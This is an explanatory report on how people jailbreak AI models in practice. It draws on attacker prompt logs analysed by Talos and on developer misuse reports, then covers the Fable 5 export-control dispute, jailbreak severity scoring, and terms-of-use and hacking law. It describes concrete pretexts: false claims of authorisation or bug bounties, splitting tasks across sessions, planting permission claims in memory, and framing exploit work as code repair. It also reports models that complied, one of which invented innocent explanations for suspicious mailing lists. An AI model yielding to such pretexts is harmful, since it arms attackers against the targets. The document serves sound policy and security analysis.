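Criminals rarely give interviews, but some have left prompt logs. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, analyses logs from AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. These tools keep logs on the user's machine, and the attackers had exposed theirs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

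Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some said they owned the target. Others described the work as a bug bounty or a hacking contest, in which people break into systems set up for the purpose. A few divided a job between sessions so that no single request revealed its purpose, or stored a general claim of permission in the tool's memory so that it applied to every later session. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks.

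| What the person wanted | What they told the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for flooding targets with traffic | It was for testing protection on home networks | The model built it, then resisted giving further help |
| A system for emailing millions of people | The recipients were former users of the sender's own site | The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent", then accepted it |
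| Access to live camera feeds without an account | It was part of a hacking contest | The model found a way to reach recordings |
| Weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram | The model was to act as a criminal hacker | The model refused, so the attacker switched to an uncensored one |

In the email case, the names of the address lists suggested that the lists came from other companies. The model accepted the claim and invented its own innocent explanation for the names.

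Some models requested proof of authorisation. One replied that testing a company's systems without authorisation was illegal, and requested a link to a bug-bounty programme or a written agreement. In other cases, repeating "bug bounty" was enough to get the model to continue. Refusals could also come too late. By the time the model refused, the person with the traffic-flooding tool already had a working version and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 televisions to run it on.

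Security professionals make the same requests and claims. One set of logs came from an apparently legitimate researcher, who had given the model a list of systems a real bug-bounty programme allowed people to test. In other cases, Cisco Talos couldn't determine whether the work was authorised. Talos's Nick Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this for a living. A model that can't check a claim must either help some liars or turn away some honest users, unless the developer verifies users outside the conversation, as Anthropic does for access to Mythos.

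Readers can't calculate a success rate from Talos's summary, "most of the time," because the group doesn't report how many logs it examined, how many requests the models refused, or how the results varied between models.

In other recovered logs the models resisted more, which suggests that a single claim of permission is not always enough. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes a campaign in which OpenAI's Codex refused several requests, including one to scan live targets without authorisation. OpenAI says that it trains Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and monitors its use for suspicious activity. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* reports that intruders into systems linked to the Mexican government tried to jailbreak Claude and repeatedly reworked their prompts.

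### What companies report about criminals and governments

Developers can see attackers even when the attackers haven't exposed their own logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some users gave Claude an official role. In one operation, probably run by a contractor for the Chinese government, the user told Claude to act as a senior government analyst while it compiled reports on dissidents.

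Others changed their wording after Claude objected. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed this out, the operator gave the criterion a neutral name and kept it. Persistence worked in another case, where Claude first refused to write a report for Chinese security officials on suppressing unrest but, after further prompting, produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

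Not all misuse involves a jailbreak, and many harmful requests may have needed no pretext. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian surveillance units, but it often helped them build surveillance software. A browser extension that collects data can look like ordinary programming out of context.

Google similarly reports that attackers often tell its Gemini model to act as a cybersecurity expert, and that one group used invented scenarios of this kind to look for weaknesses in internet routers and other devices. It also describes state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China using Gemini throughout their attacks, from researching targets to stealing data.

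Bans don't always stop such users. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and a French-speaking hacker who targeted political parties spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Companies can partly compensate by sharing information. Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service.

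Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models except one case of distillation, which means training another model on their answers. This may mean that the models' safeguards work. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, and attackers could already get what they wanted from weaker models.

### Why elaborate attacks are rare in the logs

Researchers have developed jailbreaks that use ciphers, strings found by automated search, and branching searches, but hardly any of these methods appear in the attackers' logs. The simplest explanation is that attackers stop at the first thing that works. Researchers have to show that a new method beats older ones on the same requests, while someone who wants a working tool has no reason to try a cipher if one false sentence is enough.

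The requests in laboratory collections also differ from those in the Talos logs. Many laboratory requests are plainly harmful, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and no ordinary claim of permission would make them acceptable. Most requests in the Talos logs were for programming or security work that can be legitimate, so the user only needed a convincing claim of permission. Experts attacking Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons could not easily justify their requests this way, and many used ciphers.

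This difference helps reconcile the logs with Franco's tests, in which the most successful attack on Claude Fable 5 hardly ever worked on cybersecurity requests. Franco kept each harmful request fixed, but a criminal can ask for something more innocent and build on the answer. Also, nearly all the criminals in Anthropic's report were using less protected models.

Elaborate methods may also make the model much worse at carrying out a whole task, a loss called the jailbreak tax, while a false claim in plain language lets it work normally. This matters for jobs like the camera intrusion, in which the model took more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. Attackers who still meet a refusal can switch to an uncensored model, as the attacker targeting Telegram apps did.

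People prefer simple methods even in an organised contest. Impersonation and fiction was the most popular of the seven families of attack in the Rome challenge, and Giarrusso and colleagues found that disguised text had the lowest success rate, at 9.4 per cent.

Talos's evidence shows that simple methods often work, but it is much weaker evidence that few attackers use anything else, because sophisticated attackers may be better at hiding. Suppose 1,000 criminals use simple pretexts and 5 per cent expose their logs, while 200 use elaborate methods and 0.5 per cent expose theirs. Researchers would find 50 logs with simple pretexts and one with an elaborate method, although the true ratio of attackers is five to one.

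A simple pretext does not mean that an attacker is harmless. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of a year of Anthropic's investigations, questions the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication indicates how dangerous they are. Skill still affects what people can do with the model's help. Talos found that novices could build working tools but struggled to improve them, while experts produced far more capable ones.

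### The missing totals

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. Collections of shared prompts, by contrast, include many trivial attempts. They omit jailbreaks that their inventors keep private, and they may count a jailbreak only once even if thousands of people copy it.

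No major developer publishes the share of its users who attempt jailbreaks or the share of attempts that lead to harm. The UK survey gives a rough idea of how many people try. If 36 per cent of adults used a chatbot weekly and about a quarter of those had tried to get past a refusal, roughly one adult in eleven had done so by the middle of 2024. Companies describe very few criminal and state operations by comparison, so most attempts probably had nothing to do with serious crime.

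The share of attempts that cause harm is harder to estimate, because investigators would have to trace the harm to a particular conversation. Even with complete logs, they would have to show that the model's answer made a difference, and that the attacker couldn't have got the same help from an uncensored model or by asking a more innocent question.

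## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June 2026

Two of the world's most capable models went offline in June 2026 because of a dispute over whether a jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. The US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it, following a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The model became available to the public again on 1 July.

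### The release, the report and the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day, it gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. The company considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5's safeguards had to prevent ordinary users from using it.

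Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested the new model that week. Its researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the flaws. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. This account comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown the research paper to its author, Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm. Anthropic later added that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

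Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the findings to White House officials during a call about something else, and they asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

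The government and Anthropic describe the next day, 12 June, differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government phoned at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

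The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). It did not mention American users, but US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised this and phoned Lutnick, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

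No government had used export controls this way before. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called it a significant new use of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for publicly available AI systems that people use over the internet.

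### The talks and the return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks were deadlocked. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The dispute also affected the rest of the industry. In early July OpenAI was still holding back GPT-5.6 while it discussed the release with officials.

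On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report on techpartner.news.

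### How dangerous was the bypass?

The administration reasoned that Fable 5 had the hacking ability of Mythos behind its safeguards, so that ability could be exposed if the safeguards failed. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. The government also ran its own tests, and eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the NSA concluded that someone could remove the safeguards. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick expressed the fear in his letter that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

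Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had given the researchers nothing new. In its own tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic also tested eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could produce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In its 12 June statement, the company warned that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies.

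These arguments are partly about different things. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that finding the flaws in Amazon's report did not require a model as strong as Mythos. But the technique may be able to do more than the report demonstrated, and the administration feared what an attacker could do with it, for example on code with flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

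Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave some support to Anthropic's view. In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026), he said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux operating system and have it find every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automated attacks. Stamos also organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. The letter is better evidence of their opinion of the policy than of how serious the bypass was, since Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

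She went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been any bypass, arguing that defenders routinely need to repair code and test the repairs. However, Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Moussouris is a recognised authority on reporting software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and one official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", so her review did little to bring the sides closer to agreement.

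The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. An administration source told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged that Amodei had refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

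The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials suspected a group linked to China of using Mythos. According to a Washington Post account cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The order covered Mythos 5 too, although its vetted users had no need to get past Fable 5's safeguards. This is easier to explain if the government was also worried about who had access to Mythos.

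A government was willing to force a leading model offline while experts still disagreed about whether the bypass mattered. But this one case had so many possible causes that it can't be used to predict how a government will treat the next jailbreak. Amazon's paper is not public, and much of what is known about the talks comes from unnamed people on either side.

### A demand for no jailbreaks

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts replied that every current model is vulnerable to some kind of jailbreak, with no known fix. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that better training data helps but no model generalises perfectly from its examples.

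Anthropic had acknowledged this at launch. According to CNAS, its documentation for Fable 5 reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this as universal, because on 12 June it said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that the company had released the model knowing that someone could jailbreak it. Nobody could release any leading model by that standard. Anthropic said it aimed instead to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect and stop those that worked.

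Moussouris objected for a different reason. The researchers' requests worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, so blocking them would make the model worse at defence. An attack that depends on a cipher is easier to block because few honest users write in cipher, but here the developer had to block some of the work that defenders most wanted help with.

The government eventually accepted imperfect safeguards. The reported terms of the settlement don't include a promise that nobody will jailbreak the models again, and Anthropic repeated on 30 June that it expected people to find more jailbreaks. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The official said CAISI found the first changes inadequate. Both accounts can be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one technique.

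### The safety margin and the retrained classifier

Anthropic's explanation of why it considers the bypass minor depends on its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block on purpose. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1, and clearly harmful requests score at least 0.7. If the developer sets the limit at 0.7, a jailbreak that lowers a request's score by 0.2 can get a harmful request past the classifier by reducing its score from 0.8 to 0.6. If the limit is 0.4, the classifier still blocks that request. The same jailbreak would get a request that scores 0.5 past the classifier, but that request was probably harmless. The lower limit also blocks honest users' requests that score between 0.4 and 0.7.

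For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin wider than for any earlier model. In a later explanation, Anthropic sorted requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
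| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from errors |

Most of what Amazon reported seems to belong in the last two rows, but the code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to place. Anthropic described the reported behaviour as routine defensive work, but it also lists writing exploits as high-risk. Its better argument is that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, so blocking it in Fable 5 would barely hinder an attacker.

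During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company admits the classifier flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, but it hasn't said how many more.

Moussouris had predicted this problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that most of defenders' work is routine coding and debugging, and complains that flagged requests now go to a weaker model. Large organisations may get access to Mythos, but most organisations that need help will never qualify. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign or open-weight models.

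Tests of the launch version give some idea of how much the safeguards already lowered Fable 5's performance before the retraining. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6 per cent on those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0 per cent, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 per cent of the tasks. The effect was much larger on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where Fable 5's score fell from 93 to 56 per cent when the testers counted refusals as failures. However, science questions mostly involve classifiers other than those for cybersecurity.

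Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how asking "What is protein?" was enough to move a user to the weaker model. Anthropic soon corrected that error, and in August it narrowed the margin for biology. It said it had knowingly accepted many false positives in that field because misuse could be catastrophic.

### The separate dispute over Pliny's claim

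Shortly after the release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. They said they had used several AI agents to construct the prompts, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. They also published what they said was the model's system prompt.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It accepted that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but said this was a familiar weakness of language models and did not disable the separate classifiers. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed those classifiers to obtain truly dangerous material.

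Both sides could be partly right, since Pliny may have jailbroken the model but not the service. It is harder to tell from screenshots which model wrote the answers, particularly since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has the records that could settle this, but it also has an interest in the outcome.

Schneier on Security said that Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks had been bypassed. One reader replied that Pliny's success meant little because hardly anyone else has the necessary skill, but others could copy a finished jailbreak without that skill.

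Pliny's claim and Amazon's report are easy to confuse because both appeared within days of the release. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that both Amazon's claim and another researcher's had alarmed officials, but it does not name that researcher. The technique that Anthropic retrained its classifier to block was Amazon's.

### A scale for severity

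Anthropic called the bypass minor and the government called it a threat to national security, but they had no agreed way to compare their judgements. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
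| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

Two of the axes deal with different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on how much the answer helps someone who knows about hacking, whereas ease of weaponisation depends on how much the attacker must know about prompting language models. A jailbreak might therefore be high on one axis and low on the other. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

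Assessors add up the scores and convert the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, if the developer couldn't fix the weakness soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another. This rule prevents a developer from arguing a bad score down afterwards, but not from scoring the axes too leniently in the first place.

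Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a common piece of logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial, and the other three axes would have added to the total. If someone used the same jailbreak to get the same answer today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak would then be rated CJS-0, even with maximum scores on the other axes. The floor rule doesn't prevent this drop, because the later assessment uses the tools available at that time as its baseline.

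The example makes sense, but it implies that a jailbreak becomes less severe whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even if the developer has fixed nothing. If every company measured itself against the least protected model available, each could truthfully report a low capability gain while the help available to attackers grew.

The scale would not have settled the argument over Fable 5 by itself, but both sides could have used it to see which test they needed to run. Amazon's finding is CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models captures everything the bypass could do, but it would score much higher if the same technique could reveal flaws that only Mythos can find.

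CNAS had proposed a different set of axes a few days earlier. Its "unlocks" axis resembles capability gain, and its depth axis records whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long automated task. Depth would be a useful addition, since an attack that works for one answer may fail over a whole project. CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on other companies' models, so that developers do not judge jailbreaks of their own models.

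Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposed scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used to grade software flaws for two decades. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal also grades jailbreaks partly by capability gain, so that approach has some support beyond Anthropic. But in late November 2026 Anthropic still described its scale as an early draft, and no government or rival developer appears to have adopted it.

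### Who bore the consequences

The order restricted Anthropic, and only Anthropic was threatened with penalties, but customers who had never tried to jailbreak anything also lost access to both models. There are no reports of any action against Amazon or its researchers. Anthropic went on to work with Amazon on the severity scale, and it opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

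Punishing the developer gives companies a reason to strengthen their safeguards, but it may also lead them to remove abilities that defenders use. Stamos told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. If a narrow jailbreak can take a product off the market within a day, developers could also become less willing to invite outside testing or publish what testers find.

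## What terms of use and the law say about users who attempt jailbreaks

A user who attempts a jailbreak is much more likely to lose their account than to be taken to court. The leading developers all forbid jailbreaking in their terms, and they can close an account without a court order. Whether the user has also broken the law is far less certain. The laws that might apply were meant to stop people from breaking into computers and copying films, and legislators wrote them long before anyone could jailbreak a language model.

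### What the developers forbid

The leading developers forbid using their models to obtain harmful results, such as instructions for a weapon, and separately forbid bypassing the models' protections. A user can therefore break the rules with a jailbreak that produces nothing dangerous.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbids both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". A failed jailbreak arguably circumvents nothing, but it may still count as unsolicited testing. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), its contract with individual users outside Europe, similarly bans bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations".

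Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing guardrails without prior authorisation, and lists jailbreaking as an example. Being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation", which matters because most of the requests a classifier blocks can be harmless. Anthropic also forbids using several accounts to get round its guardrails, or returning under another account after a ban.

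A programmer who rewords a harmless debugging question until the classifier lets it through may still break Anthropic's rule, even though the rule requires intent. The programmer intends to get past a restriction, and Anthropic lists asking for harmful output as only one way of breaking the rule. Anthropic's official route for such users is to apply for adjusted safeguards through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

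Google spreads its rules over several documents. Its general terms forbid "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside its own testing programmes, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) focuses more on results and bans content that helps people get round safety filters. But on a similarly titled help page about enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google counts even attempts as signs of misuse.

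Grok's developer, formerly xAI, now calls itself SpaceXSI in its terms. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) explicitly bans jailbreaking and adversarial prompting, so it probably covers failed attempts too. It exempts members of an official red team and people with written consent. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing" for an exemption. The social network X has also banned attempts to bypass its AI controls since January 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

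Meta lets people download its Llama models, so its rule against jailbreaking is a condition of the licence. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids intentionally circumventing or removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures", which covers retraining a downloaded copy as well as prompting it. For the Llama service that Meta hosts, ConductAtlas records a clause that lets the company bring abuse claims in the user's country.

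| Company | What it forbids | Who may do it anyway | Stated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Circumventing safeguards, unsolicited safety testing | Partners it approves case by case | Loss of access or other penalties, with an appeal |
| Anthropic | Intentionally bypassing guardrails | Anyone with prior authorisation | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination |
| Google | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting | Participants in its own testing programmes | Notices, then restrictions for repeated violations, with an appeal |
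| SpaceXSI | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, circumventing safeguards | Its official red team, or anyone with written consent | Suspension or termination |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Circumventing or removing safety measures | No exception in the clause itself | Loss of the licence |

Google may make exceptions to its generative AI policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit is large. A researcher can't rely on an exception in advance, because Google decides whether to grant one. In every row of the table, permission has to come from the company whose product is under test.

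These terms prohibit common behaviour. More than a quarter of the weekly chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's UK survey had tried to get past a refusal. A company is unlikely to want to ban that many customers, but the terms allow it to act against any of them it chooses.

### Who is responsible for the answer

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of six chat services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek) from the point of view of a consumer in the EU. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service, using the terms in force on 6 November 2025, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them settle their differences.

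All six companies make users liable for both what they type and what the model writes. None accepts liability for the model's answers. All six may suspend or terminate an account over a violation, but none explains which violations lead to which penalty. Only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let users have a person review such a decision.

Pandit and colleagues object that the user controls only the prompt, while the company controls the model, its training, the system prompt and the filters. EU law treats a standard term in a consumer contract as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. They conclude that many of the terms are potentially unfair by this test, though a court would have to decide. Their objection is strongest for a user who asks an innocent question and gets a defamatory answer, and much weaker for someone who works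 to get past refusals, because that person sought the result.

They also report that every service except Google's explicitly prohibits jailbreaking. The clause that ConductAtlas records contradicts this, unless it comes from a version of Google's terms they did not examine.

An individual user's liability is often more limited than it seems. OpenAI requires businesses to cover its losses if a third party sues over their use of its services, but doesn't require this of individual consumers. A contract also can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it, so a stranger injured by a jailbroken answer may still sue the developer, whatever terms the user accepted.

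### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that AI companies' terms of use bind users as firmly as the companies suggest. When they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued anyone for damages or an injunction for breaking its terms. The companies can afford to sue, so Henderson and Lemley suspect that the legal case is weak.

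The main argument against enforcing these terms is based on copyright. A model's output probably can't be copyrighted, and its weights may not be copyrightable either. Federal copyright law overrides some claims under state contract law, and courts in some parts of the United States won't enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright doesn't protect. A company that holds no copyright in the output may therefore be unable to restrict its use by contract.

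This is a good argument against terms that stop customers training rival models on a chatbot's answers. It is less persuasive against a ban on jailbreaking, which concerns how people use the company's own servers rather than what they later copy. Henderson and Lemley themselves expect terms about responsible use to be more enforceable than terms against competition. A developer suing over a jailbreak would still have to prove its losses, and one unwanted answer may cause almost none.

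The copyright argument is stronger against Meta's licence for downloaded models. If nobody holds copyright in the weights, there may be little for Meta to license, and the licence's conditions become hard to enforce. Terms also bind only the people who agree to them, so they don't bind a reader who merely copies a jailbroken answer that a user posted online.

The company can still close an account. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because private terms also discourage honest research.

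### What Van Buren changed

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed authorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. He used his own login, which he was allowed to use only for police work. Some appeals courts had treated a forbidden purpose as enough for a crime, but the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not when they use permitted parts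 for a forbidden purpose.

The majority compared the test to gates that are either up or down. It worried that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to send a personal email from a work computer against company policy. Since this decision, breaking a website's terms has been a much weaker basis for a prosecution. But in a footnote the Court did not decide whether only technology can close a gate, or whether a contract or policy can too.

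Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that many jailbreaks meet even the narrower test. (Kilovaty calls them prompt injections, using the term to include attacks by the user.) Kilovaty treats a model's content restrictions as a technological gate, and a user who deliberately words a prompt to defeat them as going through a closed gate. On this view, the answer is information obtained from a computer, whether the computer had stored it or generated it on the spot. Kilovaty also considers a carefully built attack, such as one ending in a string found by automated search, good evidence that the user acted intentionally.

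In *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty (2025) compares jailbreaking to SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a website's form to make the database behind it reveal or change restricted records. SQL injection is illegal even though the attacker only types text. Kilovaty proposes prosecuting only a limited set of harmful and dangerous jailbreaking cases.

### The arguments applied to one request

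Suppose a subscriber logs into her own account and asks a model for ransomware, and it refuses. She then falsely claims that a company has hired her to test its defences, and the model writes the ransomware.

She has probably committed a crime under Kilovaty's theory. She learned from the refusal that the gate was closed, lied to get past it, and obtained malicious code, which is one of his examples of a serious case.

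The theory fits poorly with how refusal works, however. Kilovaty describes the restrictions as "hard-coded", but refusal training only makes some answers less likely, and the same network that refused her then wrote the program. It is also hard to say what was behind the gate. The Act defines exceeding authorised access as obtaining or altering information "in the computer". SQL injection reveals records that already exist and may belong to other people, but the ransomware did not exist until the model wrote it. A prosecutor could answer that the ability to write it was already in the weights, but that is a very broad reading of "information".

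Kilovaty concedes another difficulty, which arises from the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a real barrier, which it is a crime to get past, and a speed bump. A refusal that a user can get past with one false sentence looks like a speed bump. The legality of a jailbreak might then depend on how well the developer had trained its model, which a user couldn't know beforehand.

The simplest argument against Kilovaty is that asking questions a model will answer is not hacking. The subscriber used her own login and the same text box as every other customer. Her only wrong was lying about her purpose, and the Supreme Court held that Van Buren did not violate the Act by using a database for a forbidden purpose. The comparison isn't perfect, since the police database never rejected his searches, and a court might decide that permission obtained by a lie is not permission. But the court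 would then have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't make every false excuse given to a chatbot a federal crime. Henderson and Lemley expect the Act to give developers only "limited recourse".

How the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies depends a lot on the kind of attack. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney examine different types of prompt injection instead of giving a single verdict. Small changes to the subscriber's case show why that makes sense.

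| What the person does | What they get past | How strong the hacking claim looks |
|---|---|---|
| Lies to the model from her own account | The model's trained refusal | Weak |
| Hides the request and the answer from a separate classifier | A program whose only job is to block such exchanges | Stronger, though the answer is still new text |
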